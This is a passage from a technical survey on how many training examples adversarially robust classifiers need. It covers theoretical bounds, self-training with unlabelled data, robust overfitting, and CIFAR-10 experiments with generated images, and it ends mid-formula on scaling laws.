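The theorem also covers log-Lipschitz distributions, where flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor α. The sample size in the proof is polynomial, but it exceeds 10^22 for a true-label error of 10% under the uniform distribution. It is this large partly because the task is difficult and partly because the proof is loose, so the log p threshold describes how the required sample size grows and doesn't estimate how much data a learner would need in practice.

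### Other classes of concepts

The 2022 paper on decision lists extends the upper bound to a larger class. A k-decision list checks conditions in order, each involving at most k bits, and returns the label of the first condition that holds. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, polynomially many examples are enough against log p flips for any fixed k. The polynomial is again very large. The formula for its degree in 1/ε gives 16,384 for k = 2 and uniform inputs.

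The learner for decision lists is an ordinary learner with a much stricter target for classification error, and it uses no altered inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the classifier and the true concept disagree on few enough inputs, an adversary with log p flips can reach a disagreement from at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Robustness to log p flips therefore requires no more data than sufficiently high accuracy does. They leave open whether every learner that needs only polynomially many examples for accuracy is also robust to log p flips under the uniform distribution, although results for the classes studied so far suggest that it is.

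For parity functions, robustness requires no extra data under the uniform distribution. Two different parity functions disagree on at least half of all inputs, so a learner that must return a parity function with a classification error below 1/2 has to return the true one, which has zero true-label error however many bits are flipped. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives parity functions a robustness threshold of p, so polynomially many examples are enough even if the adversary can flip every bit. Majority functions have the same threshold under the uniform distribution. Under the original-label definition, however, even the true parity function has the maximum robust error.

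### Small regions of error in high dimensions

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) derives exponential lower bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. First, they choose two concepts that disagree only on a region with probability at most 1/(100n). A training set of n examples misses this region with probability at least 99%, so the learner is likely to have a classification error of order 1/n for one of the two concepts. They then show that the adversary can move almost every input into this small region of error.

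The second step relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that is not extremely small. Suppose p = 10,000 and a classifier is wrong only on inputs with more than 5,116 ones. These make up about 1% of inputs under the uniform distribution. Half of all inputs have at least 5,000 ones, so about 116 flips are enough to move any of them into the region of error. About 232 flips are enough for 99% of inputs.

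More training data shrinks the error region, but the number of flips an adversary needs to reach it grows slowly. If the region contains only the millionth of inputs with the most ones, the adversary can still reach it from half of all inputs with about 238 flips. That is only twice as many as when the classification error was 10,000 times larger.

Diochnos and colleagues prove that the number of examples must be at least exponential in ρ²/p, even if the learner only needs a 51% chance of keeping the true-label error below 90%. The bound applies to conjunctions with uniform inputs and to linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, where Euclidean distance measures how far the adversary moves points.

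For monotone conjunctions, the later bound of 2^(κρ) is much stronger when the adversary can flip only a few bits. With p = 10,000, the earlier bound's exponent, ρ²/p, reaches 1 only at 100 flips, whereas the two-conjunction argument shows that a learner already needs hundreds of thousands of examples at 10 flips.

Diochnos and colleagues also consider an adversary who can delete a small fraction of the training examples. If this adversary deletes every example that distinguishes the two concepts, the learner cannot tell them apart. The adversary can then defeat the learner with somewhat more than √p flips at test time, however large the training set is.

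### Asking for labels near the training examples

If the training set lacks labels for altered inputs, the learner could ask for some. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of query. A local membership query asks for the true label of one point near a training example. A local equivalence query asks whether a proposed classifier is correct at every point within a given distance of a training example. If it isn't, the learner receives one of the points that the classifier gets wrong.

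Even with membership queries, the numbers of examples and queries a learner needs grow exponentially with the number of flips ρ for conjunctions that may also require some bits to be 0. Under the uniform distribution, it needs at least 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, or about a million examples and half a million queries for 20 flips. In the proof, the true concept is one of the conjunctions of 2ρ bits on a fixed set of positions, with one conjunction for each pattern of zeros and ones. A query that returns label 0 therefore rules out only one of the 2^(2ρ) candidates.

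Monotone conjunctions are easier to learn if the learner may query any input. It can start with the input whose bits are all 1, which always has label 1, and query each input that changes just one of those bits to 0. The label changes exactly when that bit is in the conjunction, so p queries are enough to identify the conjunction. When negated bits are allowed, the learner has no input that it knows in advance has label 1.

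Equivalence queries help only if they cover the adversary's full range. Suppose every training input is all zeros, and the true concept is the conjunction of either the first ρ bits or the first ρ + 1 bits. Both concepts give label 0 to every input fewer than ρ flips away, so queries with a radius smaller than ρ cannot distinguish them. An adversary with ρ flips can set the first ρ bits to 1, where the two concepts disagree. With a query radius of ρ, however, a learner can learn conjunctions on every distribution from order (p + log(1/δ))/ε examples and the same order of queries. This matches the standard rate for accuracy, so the queries remove the need for extra training examples.

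For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, the same paper proves that order (p³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough against an adversary limited by Euclidean distance. The number of queries can be infinite because the counterexamples can come ever closer to the true boundary. The number is finite if the adversary has limited precision and can use only points some minimum distance from the boundary.

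An equivalence query is like adversarial training with a reviewer who knows the true label of every altered input. In practice, an attack algorithm could propose altered inputs, but someone would still have to label them correctly. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment with handwritten characters in which the inputs a learning algorithm queried often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. Restricting queries to inputs near real examples is a response to this problem.

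### Why this does not contradict the worst-case theorems

The 2026 theorems show that robustness adds at most a constant factor in the worst case over distributions, but here a single flipped bit can make learning impossible. The results differ because one training label gives the correct answer for the entire perturbation set under the original-label definition, so the learner can check whether a classifier is robust on its training examples. The learner cannot check this from the training set alone under the true-label definition, because the test may use altered inputs that the distribution never produces and whose labels the learner cannot infer.

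In the example with two equal bits, suppose 11 and 00 are equally likely, with labels 1 and 0. The adversary can turn both into 10, so under the original-label definition even the best classifier has an error of 1/2. A learner can match this by always giving the same answer. This satisfies the 2026 guarantee, which only requires an error close to the best achievable. Under the true-label definition, the best achievable error is 0, but no learner can guarantee an error below 1/2.

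Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof does not work under the true-label definition either, because without queries a learner cannot ensure that its voters are correct on every alteration of their training examples. If it can ensure this, the usual counting arguments apply. For a finite class H, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any learner whose classifier gives the true label on every alteration of its training examples.

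### Which definition suits which application

The original-label definition suits cases where the alteration is a corruption and the classifier should recover the original answer, as with a stop sign that has a sticker on it. For images and speech, Diochnos and colleagues note that sufficiently small alterations usually don't change what people perceive, so the two definitions agree and the simpler original-label definition is enough. This definition also works when labels are noisy or no exact rule for the true label exists.

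The true-label definition suits cases where the altered input is a new case with its own correct answer. For example, if a rejected loan applicant later meets the only condition they had failed, the bank should change its decision. Gourdeau and colleagues recommend this definition when many inputs lie close to the true decision boundary, and the original-label definition when the classes are well separated.

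The choice of definition can differ even between standard image datasets. In her thesis, Gourdeau contrasts the boats and dogs in CIFAR-10, which are well separated, with the handwritten digits in MNIST, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. If the adversary can make changes that large, a classifier that still labels the altered image a 3 is robust under the original-label definition but wrong under the true-label definition.

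## Well-separated classes and unlabelled examples

When classes lie far enough apart, the two definitions of robust error agree, and an accurate and robust classifier must exist. If the classes are even further apart, the number of examples required to find a robust linear classifier need not grow with the number of coordinates p. In other cases, robustness requires more inputs than accuracy, but most of these inputs may not need labels.

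### Why separation allows both accuracy and robustness

Suppose any two inputs with different labels are more than 2ρ apart, in the distance that limits the adversary. If the adversary moves an input by at most ρ, it stays within ρ of its own class and more than ρ from every other class. A classifier that labels each point by its nearest class is therefore correct on every input, even after the adversary moves it this way. In the five-point example, inputs 2 and 3 have different labels and are one unit apart, so a threshold at 2.5 has no robust error for any ρ below 0.5.

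Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved this for any number of classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and checked whether image datasets meet the condition. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual ρ | 2ρ | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance between classes, test to training images |
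|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a handful of faulty images, such as one SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels. All the distances exceed 2ρ, so for each dataset there is a classifier with no robust error on these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. They conflict in the model of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap.

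The measurements cover finite datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distributions may contain closer pairs. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a robust classifier is easy to learn. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was still 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.231 for MNIST, both above 2ρ. A robust classifier therefore exists for those random labels too, although no learner could predict them on new images.

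Their experiments with neural networks point to the same difficulty. A network trained on both the training and test images of CIFAR-10 classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack, so standard networks can represent a robust classifier. Adversarial training on the training images alone gave about 93% robust accuracy on those images but only 43.5% on the test images. The 2024 paper *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

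Changing the training method can also narrow this gap without more data. Yang and colleagues tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for an input and its altered version. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% with the same training images.

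### Linear classifiers with and without room to spare

The number of examples needed to train a robust linear classifier depends on how far apart the classes remain after the adversary perturbs the inputs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies distributions on which some linear classifier has zero robust error.

Accuracy is easy to achieve on such data if the margin is large. The margin is the Euclidean distance from the best separating plane to the nearest input. The aspect ratio A is the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the margin. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the separating plane farthest from the nearest training example, and a classical result limits its expected classification error to order A²/n. The number of coordinates does not appear in this bound.

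Robustness can require many more examples than accuracy on the same data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any A above 20, any learner and any number of examples n, there is a distribution with aspect ratio at most A on which the learner's expected robust error is at least of order p/n. Reaching a robust error of ε can therefore take on the order of p/ε examples, compared with A²/ε for the same error in accuracy. With A = 21 and constants set to one, robustness would take about 7 times as many examples as accuracy for p = 3,072, and about 2,300 times as many for p = 1,000,000.

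A one-dimensional case shows where the difference comes from. Inputs with label 0 are uniformly distributed between −2 and −1, inputs with label 1 are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and both labels are equally common. The learner places its threshold midway between the closest pair of training examples with different labels. With one training example of each label, the threshold falls between −0.5 and 0.5, so the classification error is zero.

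If ρ = 0.5, the robust error is also zero, because every threshold in that range is at least 0.5 away from all inputs. If ρ = 1, only a threshold at exactly 0 is fully robust. A threshold at 0.1 fails on the inputs between 1 and 1.1, which make up 5% of the data. To place the threshold close to 0, the learner needs training examples close to −1 and 1, which are rare. Its robust error averages about 0.5% after 100 examples and 0.05% after 1,000.

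With p coordinates, the learner has to determine a plane's position and its tilt in p − 1 directions. This takes examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with p. Accurate classification doesn't require these examples, because many different planes separate the classes.

This gap has a different cause from the one Dan and colleagues found for Gaussian classes, where the adversary raises the lowest achievable error. Here that error is zero with or without an adversary. The lower bound matches the 2026 guarantee for voting learners, which is of order p/ε for linear classifiers and a fixed δ. Exact separation therefore reduces the number of examples needed for accuracy, but robustness can still require as many as in the worst case.

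The dependence on p disappears from the rate when some room remains after the attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the robust margin γ as the Euclidean distance from the best plane to the nearest altered input. The robust aspect ratio A_ρ is the largest distance between altered inputs divided by γ. They combine adversarial training with the perceptron, a classic algorithm for linear classifiers. Starting with all weights at zero, the learner goes through the training examples once and does the following for each:

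1. It finds the altered version z of the input that gives the lowest score y⟨w, z⟩.
2. If this score is not positive, it adds yz to the weights w.

The classical argument for the perceptron limits the number of corrections. Suppose that the best plane passes through the origin and has a weight vector w\* of length 1, and that no altered input is longer than R. Each correction raises ⟨w, w\*⟩ by at least γ and raises the squared length of w by at most R². After M corrections,

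Mγ ≤ ⟨w, w\*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√M,

so M is at most (R/γ)². If R is 20 times γ, the learner makes at most 400 corrections, however many examples or coordinates there are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the expected robust error is at most of order A_ρ²/n. They extend the algorithm to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs.

The number of coordinates can still affect the result through γ. An adversary who changes every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. For a plane whose weights are all equal in size, the ordinary margin must exceed 1.7 to leave any robust margin. As ρ approaches the largest radius that a linear classifier can withstand, γ tends to zero and the guarantee becomes useless. The bound of order p/n applies at that limit.

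### Nearest neighbours

The classes in the image datasets are separated, but not necessarily by a plane. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, can follow a boundary of any shape. Suppose the classes are at least 2ρ + g apart. An input altered by at most ρ is then at least ρ + g from every example of another class. The classifier labels it correctly if the training set contains an example of the right class less than g from the original input. Without an adversary, an example of the right class less than 2ρ + g away is enough.

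Robustness therefore requires a denser training set. If g = ρ, a new input must have a training example within ρ instead of 3ρ. Covering a k-dimensional region at a third of the distance takes about 3^k times as many examples, or about 59,000 times for k = 10. This compares two sufficient conditions, so the true ratio may be smaller.

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) shows that, as the number of training examples grows without limit, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on well-separated data converge to a classifier that is as accurate and robust as possible. Some other non-parametric methods do not. The result doesn't include a rate of convergence, so it doesn't determine how many more examples robustness requires.

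If the classes are too close, the learner can first remove training examples until the remaining ones are separated. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) introduced this step, called adversarial pruning. In the five-point example with ρ = 0.6, inputs 2 and 3 are too close. Removing input 2 moves the nearest-neighbour boundary from 2.5 to 2 and lowers the robust error from 0.4 to 0.2, the lowest possible value. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* proves that pruning followed by nearest neighbours or a kernel classifier converges to the best robust classifier on general distributions.

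### Labelling the rest of the data automatically

Part of robust error can be measured without labels. A robust error requires either a wrong answer on the original input or an answer that changes under alteration, so

rob(h) ≤ err(h) + P[ h(z) ≠ h(X) for at least one z in U(X) ].

The second term depends only on the classifier's own answers. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) points out that this term dominates in practice. It cites an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 87% ordinary accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, so wrong answers on unaltered images account for only 13 of the model's 54 points of robust error.

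In self-training, the learner first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples and uses it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to the unlabelled inputs. It then trains the robust classifier on the pseudo-labelled inputs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analyse this procedure in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues.

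In the earlier table for that model, with p = 3,072, σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, one labelled example typically gives a classification error of 0.04%. The resulting classifier can label seven more inputs with about a 0.3% chance of any mistake. Averaging all eight examples then gives a robust error of 0.8%, the same as with eight labelled examples.

Wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm even when they are common. Each input is yθ plus noise. Multiplying it by a correct label gives θ plus noise, and multiplying it by a wrong label gives −θ plus noise. If m is the number of unlabelled inputs, the average is

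w = γθ + noise of standard deviation about σ/√m per coordinate,

where γ now stands for the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. Each wrong label cancels a correct one, which shortens the signal but does not turn it in another direction. The length of w has no effect on the answers of a linear classifier. What matters is the signal relative to the noise, and this is about the same as with mγ² correctly labelled examples. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many inputs. If a third are wrong, it needs nine times as many, and if half are wrong, the signal vanishes.

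This calculation treats the mistakes as independent of the noise, which is not quite true, because the first classifier mislabels an input when the noise points against its weights. Carmon and colleagues therefore split the noise into one component along those weights and p − 1 components perpendicular to them. The pseudo-label depends only on the first component, so the others average out as usual.

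The remaining component has little effect in a noisier version of the example. With σ = 7.4, one labelled example gives a classification error of about 16%, so γ is about 0.68. The noise along the first classifier's weights adds a bias of length 3.6 to w, while the signal γθ has length 38. Reaching a robust error of 1% takes about 62 labelled examples, or one labelled example and about 130 unlabelled ones.

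Carmon and colleagues' theorem covers noise of σ = (n₀p)^(1/4), for which n₀ labelled examples bring the expected classification error to at most 1/3. Adding 288ρ²√(n₀p) unlabelled inputs to those n₀ labelled examples brings the expected robust error to at most 0.1%, provided that ρ²√(p/n₀) exceeds some constant. If every example is labelled, 4ρ²√(n₀p) examples are enough. The 72-fold difference is mostly an artefact of the proof, which assumes only that γ is at least 1/6 and so allows for 36 times as many inputs.

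Uesato and colleagues prove a similar theorem at the lower noise level used by Schmidt and colleagues. In their theorem, one labelled example and on the order of ρ²√p unlabelled examples are enough to give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the Gaussian model, this direction lies along the line through the two class centres, so labels are needed only to determine which end belongs to which class.

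All of these methods still need more inputs, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds even when every input is labelled.

The unlabelled inputs also have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues analyse a mixture in which only a share α of the inputs comes from the two classes and the rest is noise centred on zero. The irrelevant inputs add noise but no signal, so self-training needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total, or four times as many if half are relevant.

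### Fewer labels on every distribution

Unlabelled data can also reduce the number of labels needed outside the Gaussian model. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) proves a distribution-free result for a learner that has as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones. This learner can need arbitrarily fewer labels than in earlier guarantees, and a different measure of complexity determines how many. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the number of labels nearly match. Ordinary, non-robust learning has no such gap between supervised and semi-supervised methods in the worst case.

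Assuming that some classifier has zero robust error can reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Under this assumption, two inputs less than 2ρ apart must have the same label, because the adversary can move both to the same point. Suppose that ρ = 0.6 and the unlabelled inputs lie at 1, 2, ..., 50 and at 61, 62, ..., 110. Neighbouring inputs within each run are less than 2ρ = 1.2 apart, so the whole run shares a label, and one label from each run determines all 100. Without the assumption, if H allowed all 2^100 labellings, no label would determine any other.

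The six-input class from the section on proper learners is more extreme. Every classifier in it gives label 1 to all six unaltered inputs, so the labels contain no information. A proper learner still needs examples to determine which inputs occur before it can return a robust classifier, but those examples can be unlabelled.

The 2026 theorems for voting learners are stated in terms of labelled examples, whereas Attias and colleagues count labels separately from inputs.

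### The experiments of 2019

Uesato et al. and Carmon et al. both tested self-training on images by hiding the labels for part of a dataset. This let them compare training on the same images with and without labels. The table gives robust accuracy on test images.

| Experiment | ρ | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With labels on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues: 4,000 labelled, 32,000 unlabelled | 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
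| SVHN, Uesato and colleagues: 1,000 labelled, 60,000 unlabelled | 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, Carmon and colleagues: 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

In all three experiments, the unlabelled images gave more than 90% of the improvement that labelled ones gave. The shares for the first two rows are about 94% and 91%, slightly less than the "over 95%" that Uesato and colleagues report.

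Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 by training the first classifier on between 500 and 20,000 images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, self-training beat the best method without unlabelled data by 6.3 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a classifier that is wrong 48% of the time is still far better than chance, whereas in the two-class Gaussian model it would be barely better. Ordinary accuracy, by contrast, fell by about 0.8 points for every additional point of wrong pseudo-labels.

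Both groups then added new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images that includes CIFAR-10, to the full CIFAR-10 training set. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images with a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes and reject everything else. Their model had 62.5% robust accuracy against the strongest attack they tried at ρ = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Its ordinary accuracy was also higher, 89.7% compared with 84.9%.

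Several variations on this experiment help to explain the gain:

- Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the second stage has to train for robustness.
- Stronger data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the labelled images, gave essentially no gain in robustness.
- With 100,000 unlabelled images, the gain was about half as large as with 500,000.
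- With labels on only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the model was more robust than supervised models that used all 50,000 labels.

Carmon and colleagues also raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at ρ = 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which a proof rules out every attack within the radius. It doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack, whereas the other figures could fall if someone found a stronger one.

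The results of Uesato and colleagues depended heavily on the attack used. With 200,000 extra images and the same network size as TRADES, their model gained 5.1 points against a standard attack but only 0.8 points against a stronger one. A much deeper network raised the gain against the stronger attack to 3.7 points. With 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy under the stronger attack fell below that of TRADES. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues gained from the same number of images, but they selected the images and trained their model differently.

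Choosing these extra images relied on some human labelling. Both groups selected them with classifiers trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images, and Uesato and colleagues first restricted the collection to images found by searching the web for the names of the ten classes. The search terms acted as rough labels, so the Tiny Images experiments show the value of cheap, imperfect labelling as well as unlabelled data.

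## Image classifiers: what the measurements show

The 2019 experiments added images to complete datasets. A year earlier, alongside their theorems on Gaussian classes, Schmidt and colleagues had trained networks on smaller and smaller subsets of three image datasets and recorded how ordinary and robust accuracy changed.

### Learning curves for digits, house numbers and photographs

Schmidt and colleagues drew random, class-balanced training subsets from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. SVHN is the most informative of the three because it has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where the curves level off.

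They trained and tested with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts from a randomly altered copy of an image. It repeatedly changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the network's loss, then moves any pixel that is more than ρ from its original value back within that limit. For each training-set size and test radius, they report the best result over the training radii and network sizes they tried.

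The networks needed significantly more training images to reach any given accuracy on attacked test images than on unaltered ones. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. Schmidt and colleagues plotted these results but did not report the ratio between the numbers of training images needed.

The later experiments of Uesato and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many more labelled images robustness requires on CIFAR-10. If their least accurate ordinary classifier had the smallest training set, 500 labelled images were enough for 52% ordinary accuracy. Their robust classifiers passed 52% robust accuracy somewhere between 4,000 and 36,000 labelled images, which is between 8 and 72 times as many.

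The ratio depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. One of the same ordinary classifiers had 77% accuracy after training on at most 20,000 images. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, listed no CIFAR-10 model with 77% robust accuracy at ρ = 8/255, although some listed models had trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images.

Ratios like these depend on the training method. If a network reaches 80% accuracy with n training images, then n images are enough for that accuracy on that dataset, but a better learner might need fewer. Only a proof that covers every learner, like the one for Gaussian classes, can establish that robustness requires more data.

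In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network (WideResNet), a common design for image classification, on the full CIFAR-10 training set. It classified nearly all of its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack. They suggested that the dataset may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

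### A fixed first layer for MNIST

One of their own experiments shows how much the need for data can depend on the network. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, as in the Bernoulli model where rounding removed the extra cost of robustness. Schmidt and colleagues therefore replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. It turns each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, into the two numbers

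max(x − ρ, 0) and max(x − (1 − ρ), 0).

With ρ = 0.1, both outputs for a black pixel are 0. They stay at 0 if the adversary raises the pixel to 0.1, so changes to the black background never reach the rest of the network. White pixels get less protection, because lowering one from 1 to 0.9 changes the outputs from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.

With this layer, the networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At a radius of 0.1, adding the layer brought robustness close to the best known at the time, with no other change to the network or the training method. The original network could have learned the same filters from data, so part of the benefit of the extra MNIST images came from learning a processing step that a designer can build in. The same approach made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

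### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train a network for as long as they can, because its performance on new data tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that with adversarial training, robust performance on new data can get worse instead. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at ρ = 8/255 and lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the training set. The robust test error soon dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while the robust training loss kept falling, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

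The effect appeared on all four datasets tested. The table gives robust test errors against an adversary who can change each pixel by up to ρ.

| Dataset | ρ | Lowest error during training | Error at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
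| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The lowest errors slightly understate the true error because they come from choosing the best point in training using the test images. Early stopping, the practical remedy, chooses that point using separate held-out images.

Robust overfitting makes it hard to tell a shortage of data from a fault in the training method. With the same 50,000 images and the same network, robust accuracy is 56.8% if training stops early and 48.6% if it runs to the end. Anyone who plots a learning curve from fully trained networks will wrongly attribute that 8.2-point difference to the dataset. The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues measured is close to the lower figure, so early stopping might have raised it.

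Comparisons between methods suffer from the same confusion. TRADES seemed to be a clear advance on plain adversarial training, with a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training does just as well if it is stopped at the right time. When they ran TRADES, its robust error fell to 44.1% at best, then rose to 50.6% by the end of training.

Yet overfitting is also to be expected when the training set is too small. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, networks of different sizes, penalties on large weights, and altering the training images by cutting out patches or blending pairs of images. None of these alone improved significantly on early stopping. Only semi-supervised training with additional unlabelled images did better, producing better models at some points in training, although its results varied widely from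 one pass through the training data to the next. More data and a better stopping rule can therefore relieve the same problem, so a gain from adding images does not show whether the original training lacked data or a good stopping rule.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many large networks can have almost no robust training error and still have low robust test error, provided the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation radius meet certain conditions. The proof constructs these networks but does not show that adversarial training finds them. They also conclude that some gap between robust training and test error is inevitable.

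Adversarial training can succeed or fail by chance, even with the same training images. Some fast forms attack each image with a single step, and they can suffer a separate failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks suddenly collapses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one fast method failed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With the same images and a safeguard that monitors training, all four runs succeeded, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45%.

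### Better results from the same images

Other researchers have raised robust accuracy with the same dataset by changing the network or the training procedure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that adding a component to a small network raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99%, measured against the worst of several attacks on each image, while ordinary accuracy fell modestly.

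*Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) tested which training images need full-strength perturbations in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues identified the images that an adversary can push across the decision boundary with a tenth of the usual radius, 0.8/255 instead of 8/255. Perturbing these images a tenth as much during training barely changed the network's final robustness and improved its ordinary accuracy. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust. Some images therefore contribute far more to robustness than others, so the number of images in a training set is a crude measure of how much the set contributes.

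### Generated images

Since 2021, the largest gains on CIFAR-10 have come from artificial training images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set, and can produce any number of new ones. The table shows robust accuracy at ρ = 8/255 for three network designs, from smallest to largest, as listed on RobustBench on 2 April 2026. The year of each result is in brackets.

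| Generated images added | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.14% (2020) |
| 1 million | 56.66% (2021) | 60.73% (2021) | 64.20% (2021) |
| 100 million | 58.50% (2021) | 63.38% (2021) | 66.10% (2021) |
| 20 million, better generator | – | 67.31% (2023) | – |
| 50 million, better generator | – | – | 70.69% (2023) |

The results with 100 million generated images come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* by Gowal and colleagues. The largest network trained with these images did about as well as a network of the same design trained with extra real images, which scored 66.56% in 2021.

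Using a hundred times as many generated images added only 1.8 to 2.7 points. With the number of images fixed at 100 million, the largest network scored 7.6 points higher than the smallest. Image quality also mattered more than quantity. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model and gained a further 4.6 points with half as many images. On CIFAR-100 the same change raised the record by 8 points to 42.67%. The rows of the table also differ in other training details, so these differences are only rough estimates of each effect.

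Adding generated images raised ordinary accuracy along with robust accuracy. For the largest network, ordinary accuracy was 85.29% without generated images and 93.25% with the 50 million better ones. We would not expect this if robustness and accuracy simply competed.

How many examples robustness requires depends on whether generated images count. Wang and colleagues (2023) used no external dataset, so their 50 million generated images derive from CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. Training the generator and then the classifier is one learning procedure, and those 50,000 images are its only real input. Counted this way, the rise from 57.14% to 70.69% required no extra examples.

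In the Gaussian model, generating extra examples would not help the averaging classifier. Suppose a learner estimates the class centre from n real examples, generates a million artificial examples around that estimate, and averages them. The average comes back to the original estimate, with the same errors. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also applies to any learner that generates its own data. Generated images can help with photographs because adversarial training on the real images alone leaves some of their information unused, and because the generator's design includes knowledge of what images look like.

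Diffusion models can improve adversarial training without supplying any images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations and finds consistent improvement. This is further evidence that generated images help for reasons beyond the number of examples they add.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of model size, data quantity and data quality together. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect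 match. The FID of their settings ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images. With s for the number of parameters and n for the number of images, it is

L = A/s^a + B·(1 + FID)^v / n^b + E·(1 + FID)^u,

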